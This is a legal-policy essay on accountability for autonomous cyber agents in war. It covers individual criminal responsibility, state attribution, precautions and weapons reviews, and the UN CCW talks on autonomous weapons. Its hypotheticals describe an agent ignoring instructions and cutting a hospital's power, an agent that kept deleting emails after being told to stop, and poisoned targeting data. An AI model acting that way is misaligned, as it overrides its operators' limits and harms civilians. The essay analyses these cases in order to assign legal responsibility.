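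**Nobody could have foreseen the harm.** The officer has tested the agent thoroughly, told it to stay away from the power supply and set a time limit. The agent changes a setting on one pump, and a wiring fault that even the electricity company did not know about trips the substation. The officer has committed no war crime under either standard.

This looks like an accident. When a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, people don't say that the law has a gap because its operator goes unpunished. Someone who agrees with Sparrow might object that the agent did not choose the blackout. Suppose instead that it ignores its instructions and switches off the substation because this is the quickest way to stop the pumps. That looks more like a wrong that nobody is responsible for. But if the software is not a moral agent, as Sparrow's own argument assumes for such machines,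 its choice is not wrongdoing, and "malfunction" is a better description of the event.

Blackouts are also less often unforeseeable than they seem. The officer may have been unable to predict the exact route, but agents have ignored restrictions before, including the one that kept deleting a user's emails after repeated commands to stop. Heller calls this "predictable unpredictability" and argues that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a system they knew had behaved unpredictably. Many of these failures may therefore be cases of known risk if lawyers describe the risk as "the agent may interfere with civilian systems" rather than "the agent may switch off this substation".

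An officer may also carelessly miss a risk that could have been foreseen. One who runs no tests, for example, never learns that the agent tends to switch off the substation. Heller points out that an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, excludes the mental element of most war crimes. The law of war crimes therefore treats this officer more leniently than one who reads the test results and takes the risk, which gives people a reason not to find out what the risks are.

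| The officer's state of mind at launch | ICC, if risk-taking is not enough | Court that accepts recklessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meant the hospital to lose power | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew of a serious risk | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Could have discovered the risk but did not | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Could not have foreseen the blackout | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### Failing to stop the agent

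The officer might also learn of the danger after the launch. Suppose an alert on Tuesday shows that the agent is about to switch off the substation. The officer has a working stop command but does not use it.

The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes an article in which Bo considers whether failing to stop an autonomous weapon is a war crime. In its example, a weapon programmed to attack tanks is about to hit a bus full of civilians. The answer depends partly on how a legal system treats omissions. Opinio Juris explains that lawyers usually accept that a person can commit a crime by omission only if the crime is defined by its result. The Protocol's crimes are defined that way, so letting patients die could count as killing them. The Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack are defined by conduct, so it is harder to convict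 someone who stays silent while an attack that began lawfully goes wrong.

### The person who decides to use the agent

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that even a fully autonomous weapon "is never entirely human-free", because somebody must program it to work within certain parameters and an operator must decide to use it in a particular place. Anyone who uses it to commit a war crime is guilty, just as they would be with any other weapon. A commander who should have known and did nothing may also be guilty.

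This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine acts alone. But it does not settle whether an officer who knew of the risk committed a crime by launching the agent, because everyone agrees that the officer decided to launch it.

It may also be hard to work out whose decision mattered. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands", because programmers, companies, soldiers and politicians all contribute to an AI system. Outsiders may interfere too, as in one of Coco's scenarios, where a cyber specialist corrupts the training data of the enemy's targeting system so that it classifies hospitals as military targets. The enemy then unknowingly attacks civilians, and the person with the guilty mind is the specialist on the opposing side.

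Heller replies that having many contributors can make a conviction easier, because only one of them needs to have known. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But aiding requires a crime by someone else, and the officer in this example committed none. A prosecutor might instead accuse the programmer of committing the crime through an innocent person, which the Rome Statute allows, but would still have to prove that the programmer did more than accept a risk.

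It can also be hard to identify who carried out a cyber operation. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) distinguishes this problem from the responsibility gap and says that autonomous cyber tools combine the two. If nobody can trace the agent to the officer, even the officer who deliberately killed the patients will go free. But the problem there is a lack of evidence, which calls for better logs and investigators rather than a new theory of guilt.

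### Schieman and the blame shared by commanders

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman rejects on moral grounds Sparrow's argument that if an agent acts autonomously, from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman objects that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. Schieman argues that responsibility in war is always shared between those who kill and those who direct them. A machine cannot take a share, so the people who gave it the task keep the responsibility.

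Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and younger sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the army left him in his post. His guilt does not reduce the guilt of his superiors, who had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. Schieman thinks commanders who deploy a machine despite similar evidence are to blame in the same way.

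This is convincing as an account of moral blame, and it fits the officer who read the test results. It also covers the officer who ran no tests, because Schieman counts incompetence and neglect as moral failings. But a court cannot convict people of war crimes for every moral failing, so Schieman's reply closes much of the moral gap that Sparrow described but leaves the legal gap open. Schieman also concludes that people will have to show more foresight and competence as machines become more capable, and that many people could share the blame for wrongful killing.

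### Treating the agent as a subordinate

The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias proposed in 2020 that command responsibility should apply to commanders of autonomous cyber weapons. They also argue that a programmer outside the chain of command can count as a commander if the programmer has effective control. According to Heller, nearly all other scholars on both sides of the debate reject their view that such weapons can have a guilty mind.

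This proposal is attractive because its "should have known" standard would let a court convict both an officer who knew of the risk and a careless one who ran no tests. An officer whose agent malfunctioned because of an undetectable wiring fault would still be innocent, which seems right.

However, judges could hardly adopt the proposal on their own. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, because people must be able to know in advance what is criminal. As Crootof pointed out, the duty to punish subordinates also makes little sense for software. States could reach the same result more directly by making it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly or with gross negligence. Ohlin has proposed something similar, graduated liability for commanders. Such a law would punish people for their own carelessness, without treating a program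 as if it had committed a crime.

### Comparing agents with soldiers

Heller thinks that critics must show that autonomous weapons leave deaths without a guilty person more often than human soldiers do, not just that they sometimes do so. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, for example when the wind blows a bomb off course or when a drone operator believes mourners at a funeral are enemy fighters. If the mistake is honest, the soldier has committed no war crime, so the soldier's commander has nothing to punish.

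This comparison concerns honest mistakes, not how rarely states prosecute guilty soldiers. Weak enforcement would be a poor defence of autonomous weapons, because a state that protects guilty soldiers would probably also protect an officer who misused an agent.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) replies directly to Heller. Bo considers the comparison between humans and machines flawed, and disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, whether or not AI causes them. If the law can be made to cover more human mistakes, the fact that soldiers escape punishment today does not justify letting the users of machines escape it too.

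Heller is right that the number of unaccountable errors matters, but software errors can multiply in a way that soldiers' errors do not. While a soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank makes that mistake once, one flaw in an agent copied across a thousand units can cause many blackouts in a single night, before anyone has learned enough from the first to be on notice of it.

### The ICC prosecutor's cyber policy

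The prosecutor's draft of March 2025 covers AI in one paragraph. It describes a spectrum with AI used as a mere tool at one end and a hypothetical AI with sentience or even personhood at the other. Between them are autonomous tools whose effects their designers and users did not intend or even foresee. The draft says that cases involving AI must follow the same principles as any others, including the requirement of *mens rea*, and particularly Article 30 and the rules on mistake in Article 32. An officer who launches an agent would therefore face the same test as one who fires a missile.

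According to the NUS Centre for International Law, the legal scholar Christine Carpenter objected that this catch-all approach does not adequately address cases in which AI leaves a gap in human responsibility. Comments published by the ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the court, included a request for the prosecutor to explain how Articles 25 and 28 apply when semi-autonomous or opaque systems influence human decisions.

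The prosecutor issued the final policy on 3 December 2025. The American Society of International Law summarises it as recognising the need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility, which does not amount to a rule. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy creates no new crimes and that the court has no publicly known case focused on cyber-enabled crimes.

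The fuel-base case might never reach the ICC anyway. The draft explains that the court can act only if the crime took place at least partly in a member state or the suspect is a national of one, apart from special arrangements such as a referral by the UN Security Council. A hospital in a member state would be enough, even if the officer launched the agent from elsewhere. The case must also be grave enough, which often means serious harm to large numbers of people, and four deaths might not qualify. National courts are more likely to hear such cases, and those that accept recklessness as grounds for guilt could convict in cases where the ICC could not. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* expects the policy to guide national prosecutors as well, and warns that hackers and technology companies can also be guilty if they purposefully help someone commit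 an international crime.

### Would calling the agent a combatant close the gap?

Combatant status would not make the agent punishable, because the ICC can try only natural persons. *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (ICC Office of the Prosecutor, 2025) confirms that this excludes even companies.

Combatant status would not make the officer guilty either. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind. Combatants who kill civilians through an honest mistake do not commit a war crime, so calling the agent a combatant would not turn its error into one. Lawmakers would first have to decide that software can have a guilty mind. If they did, combatant status would be unnecessary, because civilians can commit war crimes and Article 28 also covers civilian superiors.

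Treating the agent as a combatant might even widen the gap. Coco distinguishes crimes committed *with* AI, for which humans remain responsible, from crimes committed *by* AI. If the agent were a combatant, the officer who knew of the risk could say that the agent itself decided to switch off the substation. A prosecutor might then be able to charge the officer only with poor supervision, rather than with launching an unlawful attack.

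The human's status matters more. Suppose nobody could have foreseen the blackout, and the enemy captures the person who launched the agent. If that person is the officer, combatant immunity protects them, because stopping the pumps was a lawful act of war and the deaths were an accident. The volunteer has no such immunity, so the enemy could prosecute them for the sabotage and, in some legal systems, for the deaths too, even though there was no war crime.

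The officer could still face consequences at home for carelessness. *War Torts* quotes the view that failing to seek precise information before an attack is culpable negligence and deserves at least disciplinary sanctions. An army could apply that view to an officer who launched an agent without testing it, even if no one died.

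## When is a state responsible for what its agents do?

The state whose army launched the agent may be responsible for the hospital blackout even if no court can convict anyone for it. State responsibility is separate from criminal responsibility. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation, for example by paying compensation. If the circumstances require it, the state must also offer assurances that the conduct will not happen again.

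The basic rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts treat many of them as customary law. In a 2021 statement reproduced by NATO CCDCOE, Brazil describes the rules on attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as the state's, as customary law. Brazil adds that cyberspace has no special rules of its own.

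A state commits a wrongful act if an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of the book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, explains that the Commission's rules do not generally require intent or negligence, though a particular obligation may require a guilty mind, as the ban on genocide does. Attribution therefore does not depend on whether the officer meant to black out the hospital, ignored the test results or ran no tests.

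### Whose conduct counts as the state's?

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. These organs include the armed forces and civilian intelligence agencies. If an officer of either launches a software agent while on duty, the launch is an act of the state.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. A 1929 case concerned Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from him, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible, even if the soldiers had disobeyed orders, because they wore uniforms and used army premises.

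It can be harder to tell whether someone acted in an official capacity in a cyber operation, because there is no uniform to see. Haataja's chapter describes a hypothetical official who secretly alters a state's malware to disrupt a competitor of the official's family business. If the malware runs through servers that experts associate with the state, the victim will probably take the operation for an official one.

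Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) writes that some commentators read this as including what soldiers do in a private capacity, since it is often unclear in war in which capacity a soldier is acting. On that reading, the state would have to pay if a soldier used the army's software agent to plunder enemy civilians' bank accounts for personal gain. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare contains almost the same rule, which matters for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States.

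A private contractor might launch the agent instead. If national law empowers the contractor's company to carry out cyber attacks for the state, Article 5 treats the company much like a state organ. The state is then responsible for what the company does while acting in that role, even if the company exceeds its powers.

Without such a law, the case falls under Article 8, which covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that these are three separate standards, so any one is enough. An army that hires the contractor to disrupt this base's fuel supply has given instructions, though they leave the method open. James Crawford, who led the Commission's articles to completion, thought that a state that gives open-ended instructions may be responsible for acts incidental to the task.

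According to the Tallinn Manual, if a company attacks one state's industrial systems on another state's instructions and the malware spreads to a third state, the damage there is attributable to the state that gave the instructions. If the company uses malware it made for use against one state to attack a different one, the second attack is not attributable. The blackout resembles the spreading malware, because the agent switched off the substation to stop the pumps. If the contractor had added a function that locked civilians' computers for ransom, the state would not be responsible for the extortion. Responsibility depends on what the contractor set out to do with the agent, even if the agent did something the contractor did not expect.

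Suppose a ministry posts a message urging patriotic citizens to attack the enemy's fuel supplies, and a volunteer launches a software agent in response. The attack is not attributable to the state, because general encouragement is not an instruction.

The International Court of Justice treats private actors as controlled by a state only if the state had "effective control" over the particular operation. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, it held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels but was not responsible for everything they did. The Tallinn Manual applies the same standard and concludes that even giving a group malware that it later uses is not enough. A ministry could therefore publish a ready-made agent without becoming responsible for every attack that people carry out with it. It would be responsible for an attack if it sent a volunteer a base's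 network address and asked for the base's pumps to be stopped by Tuesday, because that is an instruction.

The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser test, "overall control". Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that this test suits AI better, because opaque systems make it extremely hard to prove that a state directed a violation. The argument is weak when a soldier launches the agent, since Article 4 then requires no proof of control. The looser test would not help with the lone volunteer either, because the tribunal applied it to organised groups and still required specific instructions for individuals. The ICJ also rejected it for state responsibility in 2007.

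A state can still become responsible for a private attack under Article 11 if it acknowledges and adopts the attack as its own. Praising the attack is not enough, but the Tallinn experts thought a state might do so by deliberately using its own cyber forces to protect the attackers so that they could continue.

The ministry may also be responsible for its own conduct. According to the ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), states must not encourage civilians to violate the law of armed conflict. In *Nicaragua*, the court did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, but held that the United States had broken the law by giving them a manual that encouraged such abuses. A call to black out hospitals encourages a violation of the law of armed conflict, while a call to attack military fuel depots does not.

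| Who launches the agent | Is the launch attributable to the state? | What if the agent causes harm nobody ordered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer | Yes | Still attributable |
| Contractor whom national law empowers to carry out cyber attacks | Yes | Still attributable if the contractor was using those powers |
| Contractor on the army's instructions | Yes | Attributable if incidental to the task |
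| Volunteer whom a ministry encourages in general terms | No, unless the state adopts the attack | Not attributable, but the state may answer for its own encouragement |

### Is the agent's choice an act of the state?

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that attribution depends on human conduct that helped to cause the violation. In Boutin's analysis, when the system is a simple vision aid, the operator's conduct links the violation to the state. With an air-defence system that fires automatically, the operator has almost no time to intervene, so the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. With software that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to check, the relevant conduct may again be the decision to adopt the system.

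Boutin thinks attribution could fail for a hypothetical future AI that develops beyond human control, because its link to any human conduct could be too weak. Lawyers could then treat the AI itself as acting under the state's direction or control within Article 8, but Boutin dislikes this solution because it suggests that machines are independent agents.

Gaeta, a professor at the Geneva Graduate Institute, answers that the problem does not exist. If the decision to deploy an air-defence system is a sufficient link, the decision to deploy a more independent one should be too. Gaeta's main objection is that attribution does not depend on causation. Roberto Ago, who drafted the attribution rules for the Commission, wrote that attribution has nothing to do with natural causality, and the Commission's commentary follows him. It is enough that the people through whom the state acts were performing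 its functions. When soldiers attack with an intelligent weapon, its "unintended engagements" (strikes on targets the user did not intend) are therefore part of the state's act.

Gaeta also worries that the opposite view would make violations almost impossible to establish. States already disclose little about how they choose targets, and they could then also blame an unexplainable program.

Gaeta's argument is stronger, at least for an agent that somebody launches for a military purpose. The two differ little in practice, because Boutin also concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states and calls the fourth kind of system speculative. The fuel-base agent is closer to the air-defence system, since an officer chose its goal and released it. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, likewise argues that military AI raises no unique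 problems for state responsibility, even if it complicates the responsibility of individuals.

Haataja concludes that a state would remain responsible for its agents even if it gave them legal personality under national law, because the existing rules would still apply. An agent that depends completely on the state would count as a de facto state organ, whatever national law called it. An agent that the state merely programmed for a task would be acting on the state's instructions.

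### Does an honest machine error break the law?

Attribution establishes only that the state acted. According to the Commission's commentary, it does not show whether the act was lawful, which depends on the rule the state may have broken.

Suppose the agent mistakes the hospital's own computers for part of the base and disables them. Lawyers disagree about whether this violates the ban on attacking civilian objects. Gaeta cites Jain and Milanovic for the view that the targeting rules implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes, but holds that such mistakes don't affect whether a state has broken many of these rules. On Gaeta's view, the state has violated the ban, but if the rules do allow such mistakes, it may not have.

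A program has no honest beliefs, so the second view must apply to the beliefs of the people who relied on it. An officer's mistake might be reasonable if the officer had tested the agent thoroughly on similar networks, but not if the officer had seen it confuse hospitals with barracks. The state would then escape responsibility only if its people had been careful, which would add something like a negligence test to the law of state responsibility, where there is normally none.

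In the original blackout, by contrast, the substation may itself be a military objective if it supplies the base, and the deaths at the hospital are then incidental harm. The proportionality rule covers only harm that "may be expected", so an accident that nobody could have expected does not breach it, even if the state is responsible for everything the agent does. The duty to take precautions is also limited to what is feasible. The state has therefore probably broken no rule in the version with the hidden wiring fault, but it probably has in the version with three blackouts in twenty tests.

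A state might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that makes compliance impossible. Gaeta doubts that this would often succeed, because the conditions are strict. A state cannot rely on the plea if it knowingly took the risk of such an event, and it arguably takes that risk when it releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable.

### Crootof's war torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed that states should pay compensation for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, or "war torts", while individuals would still face prison for war crimes. States would be strictly liable for harm done by their autonomous weapons, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken care. Many legal systems impose strict liability for dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. In a later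 article, Crootof proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks. The hospital patients' families would then receive compensation even if the wiring fault was the cause.

If Gaeta is right about honest mistakes, a state is already responsible without fault when its weapon attacks civilians, so the original proposal adds less than it appears to. The later version would change more, and it would avoid an odd consequence of a rule limited to autonomous weapons. Under such a rule, a family could claim for a death caused by an agent but not for one caused by an ordinary shell. The rule might even lead an army to choose the shell when the agent would endanger fewer people. But a duty to pay for all civilian harm would be very expensive, and states at war have little reason to accept it.

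A rich state might also treat compensation as the price of using unreliable weapons. Crootof intended war torts to supplement criminal law, so a careless officer could still be punished where the law allows it. States have not adopted strict liability for military AI. Boutin suggests that they discuss whether to do so, and points to an existing model in the Commission's work on hazardous activities that damage the environment across borders.

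### What must a state do before it releases an agent?

A state can break the law before an agent harms anyone. Several rules require due diligence, which means the state must make serious efforts to prevent a bad result but need not guarantee that it will never happen. How much effort is enough depends on the risk and the state's means. A state that makes too little effort is responsible for its own failure, even when the attack itself is not attributable to it.

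Article 1, common to the four Geneva Conventions, requires states "to respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions. Under the duty to respect, a state must achieve compliance by its own forces. The duty to ensure respect extends to private people and other states, whose compliance the state must make an effort to secure.

Before the officer releases the agent, the army should train the people who set the agent's goals and give them access to lawyers and engineers. The government should also tell volunteer hackers what the law forbids, and prosecute those who commit war crimes. If the government supplies the agent to an ally, it should monitor how the ally uses the agent and stop supplying it if violations follow. Boutin adds that an army buying AI from a company must test it and ask how the company built it, because wilful blindness does not excuse the army.

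Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, which clearly include an agent that could injure people or wreck equipment. An agent that only switches pumps off may not be a "weapon" if switching them off is not an attack, but it could still be a new means or method. Whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to conduct such reviews is disputed. The ICRC derives a similar obligation from the duty to ensure respect for international humanitarian law.

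Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland set out a nine-step review for autonomous cyber tools in the book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. Reviewers first examine how the agent works, including how predictable it is, how far it can adapt and what safeguards it has. They then establish its normal or expected use and decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method. Next, they check it against specific bans, general rules such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons, other international law and domestic law. They finish with a decision and legal advice.

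If the company behind the fuel-base agent updates its model a month after the review and this changes how the agent behaves, the army should review the agent again. Few states have published anything about reviewing cyber tools. The US policy on autonomy in weapons expressly excludes systems for cyberspace operations (Haataja 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*), but this does not change the United States' obligations under international law.

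Article 57 requires precautions in attack and "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. The officer's team should find out what else depends on the fuel base's network and power supply, which would probably reveal the hospital. The team can then forbid the agent to touch the substation and build in a way for a person to take over. It can also make the agent stop on a set date, as Stuxnet's makers did (24 June 2012).

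Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, groups the precautions under four headings. Reconnaissance means mapping the enemy's network beforehand, even by spying. Coordination can mean having a second system monitor the agent. Repairs include supplying a patch to limit damage after an operation, and review means regularly checking how agents perform in the field.

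It is less clear whether a person must supervise the agent as it runs. Article 57 does not mention human control. On a strict reading, releasing an agent unattended is lawful only if people have already verified the target, there is no connection to civilian systems, the environment is stable and the agent is predictable. The officer's operation would fail this test, because the base shares its power supply with a hospital and nobody can predict the agent's methods. The case against requiring supervision is strongest for defensive agents, which may have to respond within seconds, but the attack on the fuel base lasts two days, so someone could easily have watched it.

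The defending state may one day be able to mark protected systems, in addition to separating military networks from civilian ones where feasible. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable sign that a computer system belongs to a hospital or another specially protected body. An attacker could program an agent to check for the emblem and avoid systems that carry it.

### How can anyone trace an agent to its author?

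These rules help the hospital's state only if it can find out who launched the agent. Lawyers and engineers use the word "attribution" differently, which causes confusion. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. In the technical kind, investigators trace an operation to machines and people; in the political kind, a government publicly accuses another state; and in the legal kind, lawyers decide whether the conduct was an act of that state. Only legal attribution can establish a wrongful act.

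The fuel base's defenders might trace the agent's traffic to the dentist's computer, and from there to a rented server in a neutral country. Neither the dentist nor the neutral state becomes responsible just because the traffic passed through. The defenders must still find the person who rented the server. If that person is an officer on duty, Article 4 attributes the officer's conduct to the state. If it is the volunteer, the defenders also need proof of a link to the state, which may be a single private message from the ministry.

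Investigators often recognise an attacker by familiar tools, servers and working habits. An agent that writes new code for each operation may leave fewer of these signs, and two states that use the same commercial model may leave similar ones. But the company that hosts the model may have kept the instructions given to the agent, which would be better evidence than investigators usually get.

States also have no general duty to disclose how they conduct military operations. People widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and American officials have discussed it with journalists. Nicholas Tsagourias and Michael Farrell, whom Haataja's chapter cites, think such remarks fall short of the clear statement from the highest levels of government that Article 11 requires. Even an injured state with good evidence may have no court to hear its case, because the ICJ can decide a dispute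 only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

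## What have states said in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules on particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary weapons, are in five protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. A protocol on autonomous weapons would also bind only the states that accepted it.

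The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty see this as the main obstacle, and the last protocol to ban a weapon, on blinding lasers, dates from 1995. But consensus also gives some weight to the texts the parties do agree on, because the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom are all parties and none of them chose to block those texts.

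The talks began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties replaced these with a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them. In 2023 the group received a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group could therefore draft rules without agreeing whether they would bind states.

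### What the talks imply about status

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapon systems, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is that states should not treat the technology as if it were human when they make policy. A third is that states must operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

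None of the principles mentions combatants or civilians. A later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes closer to the question of status. The version of 18 December 2025 states that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The experts had agreed to this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text was final until all of it was agreed. Still, the wording is hard to reconcile with combatant status for machines, since a combatant has to obey the law while fighting.

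The draft also says that autonomous weapons should operate under "a responsible chain of command and control", which echoes the requirement that armed forces be under responsible command. But the chain of command in the draft includes the people who use the weapon, not the weapon itself.

No state appears to have claimed that a machine could be a combatant. The consensus on the 2019 principles and Lewis and Sweeney's search of state practice both point against it. A state would also seem to gain little from such a claim, because an officer who launches an agent already has combatant immunity and the agent has no use for it.

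Under the December draft's principle on responsibility, states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to" autonomous weapons, but not necessarily for everything the weapons do. The principle rules out the excuse that the agent made the decision. In the version of the hospital blackout with the hidden wiring fault, the officer's decision was reasonable, and the principle does not make anyone guilty. It also does not lower the standard of intent at the International Criminal Court.

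The draft is also written with armies in mind. A lone volunteer has legal obligations but no chain of command, weapons lawyers or official training, so most of the draft's practical measures would not apply to them directly. States would still have to prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction.

### Human judgement and human control

Almost every state in the talks accepts that humans must stay responsible. They disagree about what those humans have to do and whether this calls for new law. Some states speak mainly of human judgement, which an officer could exercise before launching the agent by choosing the target, reading the test results and setting limits. Others insist on human control, which might require somebody to be able to follow the agent and intervene while it is operating.

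In the week after the expert group finished, delegates set out their positions at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an unofficial, automatic transcript of that meeting. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) is the source for Israel's opposition to a treaty. The table also draws on older national papers and gives their dates.

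| | Human judgement and responsibility | New binding rules? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Control and human judgement are necessary for complying with existing law | No, it prefers voluntary norms |
| Russia | Human control is important, but each state should choose its own form of it | No, existing law is enough |
| China | A weapon is unacceptable if, among other things, it runs without any human control and nobody can stop it (2022) | Open to developing rules, by consensus |
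| Israel | People apply judgement throughout a weapon's life cycle (2020) | No |
| India | The 2019 principles are the basis, and states should compare how they apply them | Not yet, it wants to continue discussions |
| United Kingdom | Weapons that select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement" (2022) | Did not ask for them in September, and wanted a mandate with broad support |
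| Austria, Brazil and other states seeking a treaty | Humans must always remain in control | Yes, in a new protocol |
| ICRC | People must keep meaningful control over the use of force | Yes |

Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. Its delegate added that such weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm that war does. The United States also relies on existing law, but is more interested than Russia in working out the details. Its delegate wanted the experts to spend several more years explaining how particular rules apply, in specialised subgroups if necessary, while states exchange information on their own practice.

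Austria replied, in effect, that leaving this to each state would produce "a myriad of national approaches" and weaken the law. The fuel-base agent illustrates the concern, because lawyers disagree about whether someone has to supervise it for the two days it runs. If Russia and Austria each decided this for themselves, the same launch could be lawful for one army and unlawful for the other. That is a reason for an agreed rule, though not necessarily for a ban.

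Many states support a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Spain said that the September report follows this approach. China's 2022 paper also divides these weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, but it defines the unacceptable ones so narrowly that very few weapons would qualify. Such a weapon must be lethal, have no human control, have no means of being stopped, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what people expect. An agent with a working stop command would not meet this definition, even if its user never monitored it.

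Switzerland wants a treaty but would accept a mix of legally and politically binding parts. Turkey opposes any step towards a treaty. According to another United Nations transcript, it told the experts on their last day that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also denied that accepting the text meant accepting it as customary law. Such statements make it harder to argue that agreement in the CCW has changed the law for everyone.

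### What the Red Cross committee wants

In a working paper for the experts' last session in August 2026, the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also recommended limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

The second limit would matter a great deal if it applied to agents that work through networks. An army's fuel depot is probably a military objective by nature, but the dentist's computer, a civilian electricity substation that supplies the base, and a commercial data centre with a military customer could become military objectives only through their use. Under the ICRC's rule, an agent could not attack any of the last three on its own, even when a human operator lawfully could. This would prevent most versions of the hospital blackout, if the agent followed the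 rule. It would also rule out many useful targets, which helps explain why military powers have not accepted it.

The limit is sensible because whether an object is a military objective by use depends on what is happening at the time, and people are least willing to leave that kind of judgement to a machine. An agent can check that a pump belongs to an army base, but it would have much more difficulty determining whether destroying a shared server would bring a definite military advantage that day.

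The ban on targeting people would have little effect on the fuel-base agent, which attacks pumps. It would apply more clearly to an agent told to kill patients by switching off their ventilators, but existing law already forbids that.

### The September 2026 report

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result". In the report, the group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, recognised that using them lawfully requires control and human judgement, and listed measures on risk and accountability. Italy noted that people can exercise this control directly or indirectly, which seems to allow weapons that nobody watches in real time.

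Support for treaty negotiations had grown while the experts worked. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for campaigners. In its August paper, the ICRC had also praised the draft for preserving "the integrity of carefully crafted formulations".

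Several of those formulations did not survive the last week. Delegates at the preparatory meeting described what was missing:

- Brazil said that the report no longer mentions the need for reliable and predictable weapons, or for traceability in their use. It also said that the prohibitions had become weaker, and that the report fails to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.
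- Panama missed practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and any reference to ethical considerations.
- France listed legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and how to put accountability into practice.

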